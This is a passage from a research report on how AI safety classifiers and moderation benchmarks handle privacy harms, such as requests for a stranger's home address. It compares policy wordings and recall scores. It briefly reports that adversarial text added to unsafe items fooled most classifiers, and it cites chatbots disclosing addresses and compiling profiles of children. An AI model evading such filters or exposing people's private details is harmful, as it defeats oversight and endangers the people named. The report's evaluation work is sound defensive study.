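GLiGuard's training may also weaken its written rule. The researchers used WildGuardTrain, AI2's training set for WildGuard, which labels messages as safe or unsafe but not by GLiGuard's categories. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assign a category to each unsafe message and marked every safe one as benign. If WildGuardTrain labelled bare requests for an address as safe, GLiGuard would have learned that such requests are benign, even though its definition plainly covers them.

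The researchers' own list of errors shows how uncertain these boundaries are. GLiGuard flagged the fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, although the test labelled it safe. It passed a request for Frodo Baggins's driver's licence number, which the test labelled unsafe. Zaratiana and colleagues reasonably question that second label, since Frodo is fictional and has no licence to disclose, though a literal rule against requesting identity numbers would still cover the request.

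### When the address is in the answer

If the model gives the address, S7 can apply, but Llama Guard 4 must still decide whether the address is nonpublic. One could argue that an address on a data broker's website, the source of some of Grok's answers, is already public. The earlier dispute over phone books raised the same question, but here the decision determines whether the filter blocks the answer. Llama Guard can only estimate from the text how private an address is.

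Meta has published a second version of S7 that avoids this problem. The prompt documentation describes the category as content with "sensitive, personal information about private individuals". It omits the word "nonpublic" and does not require a threat to anyone's security. A private individual's address from a data broker would probably violate this version. Operators can put either wording into the template or write their own, so two products running Llama Guard 4 may apply different privacy rules.

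GLiGuard's definition of "PII Exposure" covers an address regardless of its source or accuracy, so Grok's outdated addresses and the addresses of people with similar names would all count as disclosures. This suits cases where a wrong answer exposes a bystander, but the definition also makes no exception for an address that its owner has published for customers.

GLiGuard may also miss answers that refuse a request but still give harmful information, because its developers count any answer it identifies as a refusal as safe. If it classified Gemini's reply to Sherman as a refusal, it would pass the whole message, including the names of the search services.

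### Health, inferred facts and profiles

Most of these rules clearly apply to addresses. But someone might ask whether a named neighbour has depression, and the model might find the answer in an old forum post. That answer is sensitive, but it probably doesn't break Meta's definition of S7, which requires a risk to physical, digital or financial security. Someone whose diagnosis is revealed could lose a job or a friend without a threat to any of these, except perhaps their finances. Meta's other wording, about private individuals, covers the diagnosis more clearly.

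Qwen3Guard's definition lists medical records, so it comes closer than most to covering these requests. But a forum post is not a medical record, so the definition would cover one only if the classifier treated the list as examples. GLiGuard's examples of PII are all identifiers. Its rule against "unauthorized data collection" might apply, but only if one question about one person counts as data collection.

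*Aegis2.0* mentions health and beliefs in a clause after its general ban on requests for PII. The clause forbids nonpublic information that could "determine the identity of the user", and gives health data as one example. Read literally, this protects the person who is typing, but a targeted extraction request puts somebody else at risk. The clause is probably meant to protect both, but people who use it to label training data could easily disagree about whether it covers a request for a neighbour's information.

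None of these definitions mentions attribute inference. If a model infers from a person's posts that they are probably Muslim and live in Qatar, an annotator has to decide whether that guess counts as disclosing personal information. YuFeng-XGuard's "expose" could cover it, since a correct guess exposes the person. S7's "contain" could too, because an inferred religion is still information in the answer. But a classifier trained mainly on phone numbers and passwords may have no examples of inference to generalise from.

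Profiles are difficult for a related reason. Meta AI compiled the names and ages of Kalie Robins's daughters from posts that relatives had shared. A classifier might rate each fact as harmless, since a child's first name in a birthday message is not obviously a threat to security. GLiGuard's surveillance category comes closest to describing what is wrong with combining these facts. To apply it, the classifier would have to evaluate the whole answer, or several answers in a row, instead of checking for one forbidden detail.

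### Rules that depend on missing facts

Several of these rules depend on facts that are not in the conversation. Qwen3Guard's rule covers only "unauthorized" disclosure, but the message seldom shows whether the person whose information is requested has agreed to share it. *Aegis2.0* forbids any statement that violates privacy law in Europe, China, California or the rest of the United States. To decide whether a statement violates those laws, a lawyer would have to know who was processing the data and for what purpose, but a classifier has only the text.

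Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. To create the training examples, the developers trained permissive and strict versions of the classifier, ran them on data not used to train them, and labelled a message controversial if the versions disagreed. The operator chooses a strict mode, which treats controversial messages as unsafe, or a loose mode, which lets them through.

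Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes let the operator decide whether to block requests labeled controversial. This is sensible for requests for personal information, because a people-search company and a children's homework app should not have the same threshold. But if Qwen3Guard labels a bare request for someone's address controversial, a product in loose mode will pass it, even though the taxonomy has a PII category. The mode can also greatly affect overall results. On requests from the original Aegis dataset, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, loose mode scored higher, at 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode.

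*Aegis2.0* also gave annotators an intermediate label, "Needs Caution". Of 29,048 examples that people labelled, 3,840 (about 13%) received it from a majority of annotators. The paper counted all of these as safe for its models. It doesn't report how many involved privacy.

NVIDIA's rule has the opposite problem from Llama Guard's. It covers the address request, but read literally, it also forbids ordinary requests for a phone number. *Aegis2.0* includes a sample conversation, from data for training a model to keep a chatbot on topic, in which an assistant helps a user book an eye test by giving a clinic's address and phone number. Under the paper's privacy rule, both the user's question and the assistant's answer would be violations. Annotators presumably used common sense and passed exchanges like this one. If so, the classifier's real rule is narrower than the written one, and readers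 can't determine its limits from the definition.

Some evidence indicates that the written definitions matter less than the labelled examples. *Aegis2.0* compares two versions of a classifier, one trained with full definitions in its instructions and the other with only the names of 14 categories. With examples of refusals added to the training data, average F1 over four tests was 0.812 with the definitions and 0.813 without them. The tests covered many kinds of harm, so they can't show that the wording of the privacy rule made no difference. But they suggest that a classifier can learn most of its policy from examples, and the paper describes privacy as one of the less frequent categories in its data.

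The sample instructions for checking a message with a later NVIDIA guard, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, also give only the category's name, "PII/Privacy". An operator who uses them and expects the classifier to apply the full written rule is relying on it having learned that rule in training.

### Separate tools for harm and for PII

Some companies sell harm filters and PII detectors as separate tools. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rated text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, while a different Azure service detected PII. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails included both functions in one product but with separate settings, so an operator could switch on either without the other.

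This division makes sense if the main worry is that a customer will paste a credit card number into a chat, or that a company's chatbot will repeat one, because the detector can mask the number without judging anyone's motives. It works less well for a targeted extraction request, which may contain no PII except the target's name.

A harm filter without a privacy category has no rule for a bare request for personal information. The PII detector can find the name, but an operator who blocked every message containing a name would also block questions about senators, authors and the user's own colleagues. Most operators would therefore have to let names through. The request then reaches the main model without either tool having assessed whether the user should get the answer.

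At the answer, the detector has a good chance of finding a home address, and the operator can mask it. Other replies are likely to get past both tools:

- In an answer about a neighbour's depression, the detector may mask the neighbour's name, but the user already knows whom they asked about. The diagnosis remains readable.
- A reply that infers where someone lives from the pubs and bus routes in their posts may identify a small area without giving an address.
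- Directions to a people-search website, which a PII detector would pass, are not violent, sexual or hateful either.

An operator could combine the two tools by blocking an answer whenever the request names a person and the answer contains an address or phone number. That would stop many of Grok's disclosures to Futurism. It would also stop a user from getting a named dentist's office number, because neither tool can tell a dentist's office from their home.

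### What developers' own policies forbid

Developers often set broader privacy rules for their models and users than for their classifiers. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, required them to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people even if it was available online. It allowed a model to give a public official's office phone number but not their personal one. This rule covers the home-address request even if the address is publicly available, whereas Llama Guard's S7 doesn't specify whether public availability matters.

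OpenAI's older moderation dataset, by contrast, has no privacy category. An outside developer who filtered messages with a classifier built on its eight categories would not be enforcing the rule in the Model Spec. OpenAI can still apply that rule by training its own models to refuse, but a developer who uses the same filter with someone else's model does not get that protection.

Meta's documents differ in a similar way. Its Llama 4 licence requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, which forbids them to collect, disclose or infer private information about people without a legal right to do so. S7 doesn't mention collection or inference. The licence also makes users solely responsible for deciding whether their use of the model and its outputs is appropriate. A company that builds a people-finding chatbot on Llama could break the policy while Llama Guard 4 passed every request its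 customers typed.

Part of this difference is reasonable, because a use policy can forbid conduct that only an investigation would reveal, such as misuse of a customer database, while a classifier has to decide from a few lines of text in a fraction of a second. Llama Guard could not check whether a user has a court order, however S7 was worded. But the message usually shows whether the user is asking for a named person's home address, and the rules for GLiGuard and YuFeng-XGuard show that developers can include such requests in a taxonomy.

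Operators can also write the missing rule themselves if their classifier accepts one. Meta lets them rewrite Llama Guard 4's category descriptions, NVIDIA's newest guard takes a custom policy, and OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends using its models to classify content against a policy the operator supplies. An operator could give any of these classifiers a version of the Model Spec's distinction between office and personal numbers, but would need to test whether the classifier follows it.

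## Do moderation benchmarks test for privacy harms?

A classifier can have a privacy rule and still fail to apply it. Developers usually check for such failures with a benchmark, a set of examples that people or software have labelled. Several widely used benchmarks have no label for privacy, and others include so few privacy examples that results on them barely affect the overall score.

### A large comparison that left privacy out

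In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 openly released classifiers on 79,331 English texts. They took the texts from four public datasets and kept only those that fit eight kinds of harm: violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, profanity, threats and health misinformation. One of the datasets, BeaverTails, has a category for privacy violations, which the researchers deliberately removed.

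They based this decision on the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which they describe as listing safety and privacy as separate risks. They wanted to measure safety separately from security and privacy. This is reasonable, since a request for a stranger's address has little in common with a racial slur, and a single score for both is hard to interpret. But operators use the same classifiers for both. At least four of the 14 (Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4) have a privacy category that the test did not cover. The sorting was also rough, because the researchers put BeaverTails' financial crime items under privacy and removed them too.

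Qwen3Guard came first with a recall of 84%, followed by the Nemotron guard at 77% and WildGuard at 74%. Llama Guard 4 came twelfth at 33%. This ranking is poor evidence that Qwen3Guard would also catch more requests for home addresses than Llama Guard 4, because the order changes greatly from one harm to another. EthicalEye, a small model that ranked eighth overall, had the highest recall on profanity (92%) and harassment (90%) but caught only 19% of the violent items. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent items and 12% of the profane ones. It has no category for profanity, so some of its low score probably reflects a difference in policy.

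The mix of sources limits the results further. About 85% of the items, including all the harmless ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with toxicity scores from Perspective API, Google's tool for rating comments. The precision figures therefore reflect how often a classifier wrongly flags fairly inoffensive web text, not how often it would flag a request for a dentist's phone number.

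### What the common datasets cover

OpenAI's moderation dataset has eight categories, none of them for privacy. It comes from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), and its texts were taken from a public archive of web pages and from a language model. A copy on Hugging Face, mmathys's *openai-moderation-api-evaluation*, has 1,680 samples. OpenAI was still using the public samples in September 2024, when it scored a newer moderation model on them and on collections of hateful posts, toxic comments and erotic Reddit comments (*omni moderation information for developers*).

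*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labels 10,166 messages that people typed into a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. Real user messages are rare in this field, but the labels cover only toxicity and jailbreaking (trying to trick a model into breaking its rules). Toxicity here means offensive, sexist or hateful language and some other undesired content, so the researchers would probably have labelled a polite request for a stranger's address non-toxic. A classifier that flagged such a request would then lose precision, which would give a developer tuning a classifier to do well on ToxicChat a slight reason to weaken its privacy rule.

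*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether chat models carry out 510 harmful tasks. Its seven categories include cybercrime, harassment and illegal activities, but not privacy. The researchers used four AI companies' use policies to develop the tasks, and looked for ones where a model could do more harm than a search engine. A request for an address that a data broker already publishes would fit that standard poorly. This may partly explain why privacy is missing, although not every task had to meet the standard. According to Harsh and colleagues, the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, another set of forbidden requests for testing chat models, cover violence, sexual content, hate and harassment, non-violent crimes, illegal goods and disinformation. Either dataset could still include a request for personal information under another heading, such as harassment, but a model that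 complied would not be scored as failing on privacy.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has a category for privacy violations, which it defines as invasions of someone's privacy, including accessing, using, disclosing or collecting personal data without authorisation, as well as stalking and doxxing. According to *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024), the larger version of the dataset has 14,774 privacy labels for training and 1,743 for testing. Together, these labels make up about 5% of the dataset's 333,963 entries. Each entry is one annotator's judgement, and each question-and-answer pair received 3.34 judgements on average, so the privacy labels probably cover about 5,000 distinct pairs.

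BeaverTails labels each question and answer as a pair. If someone asks for a private address and the model refuses safely, the pair counts as safe, so the label doesn't show whether a filter should have flagged the request. A pair with an innocent question and a harmful answer counts as unsafe. When the customer asked for a pharmacy's number and received Fernando's, for example, a classifier given only the question would have been right to pass it. Harsh and colleagues tested their classifiers only on prompts, so even if they had kept the privacy items, some of the labels might have been wrong for that purpose.

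*Aegis2.0* has a similar weakness. Its annotators labelled whole conversations, and the researchers then used the majority vote as the label for the user's message. Three language models voted separately on whether the answer was harmful. The weakness affects only about half of the 34,248 samples, because the rest are single messages with no answer.

WildGuardTest suits targeted requests better because its annotators labelled the request and the answer separately. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports 81 test prompts that seek individuals' private information. Of these, 57 are direct requests and 24 are adversarial, meaning the researchers disguised them with tactics from real jailbreaks. The 81 make up about 11% of the 754 harmful prompts and 5% of all 1,699. The researchers group them under a broader privacy heading with 50 prompts about organisations' sensitive information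 and 31 about copyright, so only half the prompts under that heading concern people's privacy.

| Dataset | Source | Privacy category | Items labelled as privacy | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | Markov and colleagues | None | None of 1,680 | Testing classifiers |
| ToxicChat | Lin and colleagues | None | None of 10,166 | Training and testing classifiers |
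| HarmBench | Mazeika and colleagues | None | None of 510 | Testing chat models |
| StrongREJECT | Harsh and colleagues | None | None of 313 | Testing chat models |
| BeaverTails, larger version | Ji and colleagues | Invasion of privacy, including unauthorised disclosure or collection of personal data, stalking and doxxing | 16,517 of 333,963 judgements | Training and testing classifiers and chat models |
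| WildGuardTest | Rao and colleagues | "Private Information (Individual)" | 81 of 1,699 prompts | Testing classifiers |
| Aegis 2.0 | *Aegis2.0* | Requests for PII, or mention of it | One of 12 core categories; 1,984 test items in all | Training and testing classifiers |

### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful items, of which 30, or 3%, concern privacy. A classifier catches 10% of the privacy items and 95% of the others. Its overall recall is

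0.03 × 0.10 + 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9245

or about 92%. If it had caught 95% of the privacy items too, its overall recall would have been 95%. A classifier that misses nine out of ten privacy violations therefore scores less than three points below one that catches almost all of them.

Readers also can't work out privacy recall from the overall figure. In a benchmark with the same 3% share of privacy items, an overall recall of 92% is consistent with any privacy recall from 0% to 100%, because recall on the other items would only have to range from about 95% to 92%.

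Giving each category equal weight helps somewhat. But with 13 categories, as in Meta's average for Llama Guard 4, a classifier with 10% recall on privacy and 95% on each of the others would still average a respectable 88%. A reader could easily conclude that the classifier is just slightly weaker in general.

In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis lists requests for PII among the things a filter on user messages should catch. The company also wrote a policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models that forbids doxxing and exposing private information. But the comparison's headline score is the average F1 on prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. XSTest has 450 prompts and is designed mainly to detect over-refusal.

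Suppose a classifier catches 90% of WildGuardTest's harmful prompts that don't involve privacy and wrongly flags 8% of the harmless prompts. Its F1 on that dataset would be about 0.91 if it also caught all 81 privacy prompts and 0.84 if it caught none. The headline score is an average of three datasets, so it would differ by only about two points, leaving aside any privacy prompts in XSTest. Two classifiers could easily differ by that much for reasons unrelated to privacy.

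Publishing results by category solves this problem. Harsh and colleagues report results for each of their eight harms, showing that Llama Guard 4 caught 82% of the items on suicide and self-harm despite an overall recall of 33%. Those 173 items are only 0.4% of the unsafe examples, so they barely affect the overall figure. A separate row for privacy would have been just as informative.

A category score also needs to be based on enough prompts. If a classifier caught 60% of WildGuardTest's 81 privacy prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 71%. For the same score on the 24 adversarial prompts alone, it would run from about 40% to 80%. The dataset can show that a classifier misses nearly all such requests, but it can't reliably distinguish two classifiers whose scores differ by ten percentage points.

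### What the privacy items contain

Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write WildGuard's direct harmful requests. They listed narrow topics within each category, gave the model a topic and a description of its category, and asked for specific, realistic requests that a language model should refuse. GPT-4 therefore chose any people named in the requests. These people are probably invented or famous, and are unlikely to be private individuals whose names appear on only a few web pages.

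The researchers also had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Two examples from the training set ask for the address of the World Health Organization's main office and the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick*. Such examples help train a classifier not to flag every message that mentions an address or an identity number. Both are easy cases, because one concerns a public institution and the other a fictional character. A request for a local councillor's home address, or for the mobile number of an estate agent who works from home, would be harder to judge.

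Ji and colleagues gave BeaverTails' annotators more practical guidance. Home addresses, personal contact details and income count as non-public, and a model should refuse to give them even if the user claims to be a relative, because it can't verify the relationship. It may give the location of a company's office and reasonable public information about public figures, such as how many children Bill Gates has. These instructions settle more cases than most of the written taxonomies, but annotators still have to decide who counts as a public figure.

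BeaverTails' labels don't show whether a disclosed detail is true. Ji and colleagues generated the dataset's answers with Alpaca-7B, a small model released in 2023, at a setting that makes its output more random. They told annotators to judge correctness only when an answer concerned personal safety, law or morality, and annotators could rarely have verified a private address anyway. An invented phone number would therefore receive the same label as a real one. Since language models often make up realistic phone numbers, many of the disclosures in BeaverTails may be invented.

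This matters less for testing a classifier than for measuring harm. A classifier can't look up an address either, so it's fair to expect it to flag anything that looks like a private one. But counting the privacy violations in BeaverTails would show only how often Alpaca appeared to expose someone.

The conversations are also short. WildGuardTest pairs one request with one answer, and ToxicChat keeps only a user's first message. Ji and colleagues took the opening question from longer dialogues, and the training samples for the Aegis 2.0 classifiers have at most one message and one reply. These tests can't show whether a classifier would notice someone building a profile over several questions, as happened when Kalie Robins followed Meta AI's suggestions about her daughters. Artificial Analysis lists longer conversations and the use of outside tools as priorities for future benchmarks.

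Artificial requests may also differ from what people actually type. Lin and colleagues trained copies of the same small language model on different collections of toxic text and tested them on real user messages from ToxicChat. The copy trained on ToxiGen, which is machine-written, had an F1 of 31%, while the copy trained on ToxicChat's own data reached 72%. This is only indirect evidence about privacy, because the experiment concerned toxicity and ToxiGen's texts are not requests to a chatbot. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a classifier with high recall on GPT-4-written requests for private information would have similarly high recall on requests from real users.

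### Why benchmarks avoid real private people

A more realistic benchmark could harm the people named in it. Researchers would have to include the names of real private individuals to test requests about them, and their correct addresses or phone numbers to check the answers. Anyone who downloaded the file would then have those details.

The file might also end up in the training data of later models. Models are more likely to reproduce details that appear often in their training data, and a popular benchmark can have many copies online. Publishing someone's address to test for leakage could therefore make a future model more likely to leak it.

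Dataset builders have tried to protect the personal information in their data. Lin and colleagues replaced emails, phone numbers and addresses in ToxicChat with placeholders. Because some personal details might remain, they labelled the messages themselves rather than hire outside workers, and said they would require people to request access to the data. Markov and colleagues masked possible PII in the customer messages they used for training, and withheld their test set of customer messages "for privacy and legal reasons".

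Invented names are a good substitute for the names of real private individuals when testing a filter that checks requests. The filter's only input is the text, so a request for an invented schoolteacher's address poses much the same problem as a request for a real schoolteacher's address. Famous names are less suitable because the filter may recognise them and apply a different standard.

Invented names work much less well for testing a chat model, especially one with web search. An invented person has no real address to find, so a model that would readily disclose a real person's address may reply that it found nothing, and the tester could mistake this for good behaviour. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who agree to have their details searched for, and keep the test private. Outsiders then could not inspect the items or repeat the test, so they would have to trust the published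 score.

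## How often do safety classifiers catch privacy violations?

In published tests, safety classifiers catch between 0% and 95% of privacy violations, depending on the classifier and on what the researchers count as a violation. Two recent comparisons report privacy results separately, one for breaches of data protection law and the other for a broader privacy category. Two more report only overall recall across privacy and many other harms, so they are weak evidence about requests for a stranger's address.

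### Nineteen classifiers and the GDPR

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 classifiers on examples based on more than 150 real policies, including platform rules, company codes of conduct and laws. The part of the dataset on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, uses 16 categories and 65 rules drawn from regulatory documents, academic work and expert commentary.

A language model then wrote unsafe requests, each of which an assistant could fulfill only by breaking one of the rules. Some requests follow the facts of real GDPR court cases. The model was told to make the violations subtle but still clear.

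The dataset also contains safe examples. In the social media, workplace and education parts, a model created these by changing unsafe texts as little as possible so that their purpose became harmless, such as reporting misconduct instead of committing it. For the GDPR part, a model wrote the safe requests separately from the unsafe ones, using the same categories and rules. It was told to cover sensitive subjects, such as biometric data and children's data, and was given suggestions of alarming words, such as "fraud" and "suicide". This makes the test harder than ordinary traffic, so a classifier's false-positive rate on it is probably higher than most operators would see.

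The GDPR part also contains conversations, each with a harmful request and an answer. The answer helps with the request in the unsafe conversations and steers away from it, without openly refusing, in the safe ones. To do well, a classifier has to assess the answer, because flagging every conversation with a harmful request would mislabel all the safe ones.

The table gives the results as percentages. Average recall weights requests and conversations equally.

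| Classifier | Average recall | Requests: recall / false positives | Conversations: recall / false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard (AI2) | 90.2 | 88.2 / 74.0 | 92.2 / 88.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 87.8 | 94.1 / 51.4 | 81.6 / 21.3 |
| MD-Judge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 84.9 | 87.6 / 21.5 | 82.2 / 21.2 |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 81.6 | 84.4 / 13.1 | 78.8 / 49.9 |
| Granite Guardian 5B (IBM) | 80.0 | 86.1 / 22.1 | 73.9 / 11.2 |
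| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 74.0 | 69.6 / 10.3 | 78.4 / 30.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 60.2 | 48.2 / 5.6 | 72.3 / 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 52.9 | 44.0 / 48.0 | 61.8 / 59.1 |
| Aegis Permissive (NVIDIA) | 45.7 | 44.8 / 3.8 | 46.7 / 15.8 |
| Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon) | 35.6 | 34.3 / 7.0 | 36.8 / 22.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 24.5 | 12.9 / 2.1 | 36.0 / 3.1 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation model | 10.5 | 12.9 / 2.4 | 8.1 / 2.3 |
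| Llama Guard 1 (Meta) | 9.8 | 7.7 / 0.3 | 11.9 / 1.2 |
| MD-Judge 1 (OpenSafetyLab) | 4.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.8 / 0.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 4.6 | 5.8 / 1.3 | 3.4 / 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 3.4 | 6.5 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| OpenAI's text moderation model | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

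The median classifier caught 36% of the violations, and eight of the 19 caught less than 11%. ShieldGemma and Azure's harm filter had no privacy rule to apply, and OpenAI's moderation models probably had none either, which explains some of the lowest scores. Kang and colleagues kept each system's default settings, so the scores for Bedrock and Azure may leave out what Amazon's and Microsoft's separate PII detectors can catch.

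### What high recall can hide

WildGuard had the highest average recall, 90.2%, but an F1 of only 66.4%. Since F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R), these two figures are enough to work out its precision:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = (0.664 × 0.902) / (1.804 − 0.664) ≈ 0.525

So only slightly more than half of the items WildGuard flagged were unsafe. The results are consistent with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, so a classifier that flagged items at random would have a precision of about 50%. The equal numbers also make it possible to estimate the false-positive rate:

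R × (1 − P) / P = (0.902 × 0.475) / 0.525 ≈ 0.82

The detailed results confirm this estimate. WildGuard flagged 74% of the safe requests and 88% of the safe conversations, an average of 81%. It caught most violations largely because it flagged most inputs, whether or not they were safe.

Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall gives a simple measure of how well a classifier separates unsafe items from safe ones. A classifier that flags at random scores about 0 points and a perfect one scores 100. WildGuard scores 14 on requests and 4 on conversations. Bedrock scores 27 and 15, even though its recall is well under half of WildGuard's. MD-Judge 2 scores 66 and 61, so its average recall of 85% is much more useful than WildGuard's 90%.

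The best choice depends on whether the operator wants to check requests or conversations. Aegis Defensive was best at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, with a score of 71, but scored only 29 on conversations because it flagged half of the safe ones. Granite Guardian 5B did best on conversations, with 63. The smaller Granite Guardian 3B had the highest recall on requests, but flagged 51% of the safe ones.

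Llama Guard 3 1B is a clearer case of misleading recall. On the GDPR requests, it flagged 48% of the safe items and 44% of the unsafe ones, which is no better than guessing. Yet its average recall of 53% makes it look much better than the 8B version, which averaged 24%. Kang and colleagues cite the 1B version's higher average F1 across their whole dataset as evidence that a larger classifier is not always better.

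The averages also hide large differences among the 16 GDPR categories. In one category, WildGuard caught every unsafe request and wrongly flagged only 15% of the safe ones. In another, it caught 41% of the unsafe requests and flagged all of the safe ones. MD-Judge 2 caught 54% of the unsafe requests in that second category and wrongly flagged only 4% of the safe ones, so at least some of the unsafe requests could be distinguished from the safe ones. LLM Guard's recall on requests ranged from 23% to 94% across categories.

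Deliberate evasion reduced these scores much further. Kang and colleagues took unsafe GDPR items that five of the better classifiers had all flagged and added text intended to make a classifier label them safe. This worked on 88% of the items for Aegis Defensive, 92% for MD-Judge 2, 97% for Granite Guardian 5B and 99% for LLM Guard, but only 36% for WildGuard. WildGuard's lower rate may be partly because it tends to flag almost everything, which makes it harder to push towards a "safe" verdict.

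### Why Llama Guard's recall fell

Recall on the GDPR items fell from 60.2% for Llama Guard 2 to 24.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 3.4% for Llama Guard 4. The results by category imply that Llama Guard 4 flagged four of 1,600 unsafe conversations. But recall for OpenSafetyLab's classifier rose from 4.9% for MD-Judge 1 to 84.9% for MD-Judge 2.

Llama Guard improved on some measures even as it got worse on others. When Kang and colleagues tested four versions against Instagram's policies, average F1 rose from 0.29 for Llama Guard 1 to 0.61 for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 caught 55% to 60% of violations in the three social media groups. Its false-positive rate on the GDPR items was under 1%, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 2, which wrongly flagged 31% of the safe conversations.

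The narrow wording of Meta's privacy category, S7, could account for much of the low recall. Many of the unsafe GDPR answers probably explain how to mishandle data without revealing anything about a particular person, and Llama Guard 4 would be following S7 if it passed them. If so, the result shows that Llama Guard 4 is a poor tool for enforcing data protection law, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the classifier would catch an answer containing a stranger's address.

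The same caution applies to all 19 systems. Kang and colleagues arrange the GDPR categories into five groups: transparency, people's control over their own data, profiling, data governance and security. A request for help keeping customer records after people have withdrawn consent would belong in this test, although it does not seek anyone's private details. Some of the dataset's social media categories are closer to what Futurism's journalists asked Grok, such as X's category for privacy and personal information and Discord's for privacy and doxxing. The GDPR scores do not cover these.

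### Real failures and mixed benchmarks

Real incidents avoid the weakness of model-written requests. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 in which a chatbot misbehaved and most or all of the conversation was public. They also made a safe version of each conversation by having GPT-4o draft better chatbot replies and then editing them by hand.

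Ten moderation systems were tested on both sets. Of the 68 failures, Google's Perspective API caught 7 (10%), OpenAI's moderation service caught 8 (12%), and Llama Guard, combined with a filter for prompt injection, caught 29 (43%). Azure caught 33 (49%) but scored near zero on the GDPR items. LLM Guard, here a package of small models and hand-written checks, caught the most, 52 (76%).

LLM Guard also flagged 35 of the 68 safe conversations, a false-positive rate of 51%. Le Jeune and colleagues give the figure as 40% because they divided the false alarms by everything the system flagged instead of by the number of safe conversations. Azure had lower recall but flagged only one safe conversation.

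"Privacy violation", defined as inappropriate disclosure of personal or sensitive information, is one of the ten types of failure in the dataset, but the study doesn't report detection rates for each type. The overall figures are a poor substitute because more than a third of the failures are misinformation, which a classifier can't reliably detect without access to the facts. A classifier could therefore catch nearly all privacy violations and still have a mediocre overall score.

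The scoring could also give a system credit for the wrong reason. For systems that check one message at a time, a single flag anywhere in the conversation counted as catching the failure. A filter could flag a user's rude question, miss the chatbot's disclosure of someone's phone number, and still count as successful.

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models as moderators. GPT-4o caught 61 failures (90%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 (88%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 (75%), and none flagged more than five safe conversations. But the researchers gave these models definitions of all ten types of failure, including privacy violations, while most of the moderation systems applied their own policies, so the comparison tests the rules as well as the models. The results are still encouraging for operators who can write a rule and afford to run a large model on every conversation.

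*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks into one test, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Hu ran four dedicated classifiers on six of the benchmarks, leaving out the one about everyday moral judgements.

| Classifier | Harmful items missed | Benign items flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
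| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |

These figures are averages over many harms, and Hu does not report privacy separately. ShieldGemma, which covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items from BeaverTails. This supports the idea that a classifier tends to miss what its policy leaves out, although the 50.2% also includes harms that ShieldGemma does cover. Privacy probably contributed little to that figure, because BeaverTails supplied only about 100 harmful items and, judging by the full dataset, perhaps ten of them involved privacy.

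WildGuard wrongly flagged 13% of benign items in Hu's tests, compared with 81% of benign GDPR items. Its training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks Hu used, which may have helped it, but only on that benchmark. Most of the gap is more likely because the safe GDPR items deliberately combine sensitive subjects with alarming words, and the safe conversations begin with harmful requests. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often WildGuard flags harmless questions about people.

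A high miss rate may also be a reasonable choice. Hu compares classifiers by their expected cost per item:

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Suppose that 1% of items are harmful (π = 0.01). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm (λ = 10), the average loss per item, counting a false alarm as 1, is 0.08 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.14 for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 is then the better choice, even though it misses a third of the harmful items. If a miss is 100 times as bad (λ = 100), the losses are 0.39 and 0.24, and WildGuard is better.

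The larger weight seems better for home addresses, because the victim can't take back a disclosure, and the smaller one seems better for office phone numbers. A single threshold for all personal information will therefore work poorly for some requests.

### A newer test with a separate privacy score

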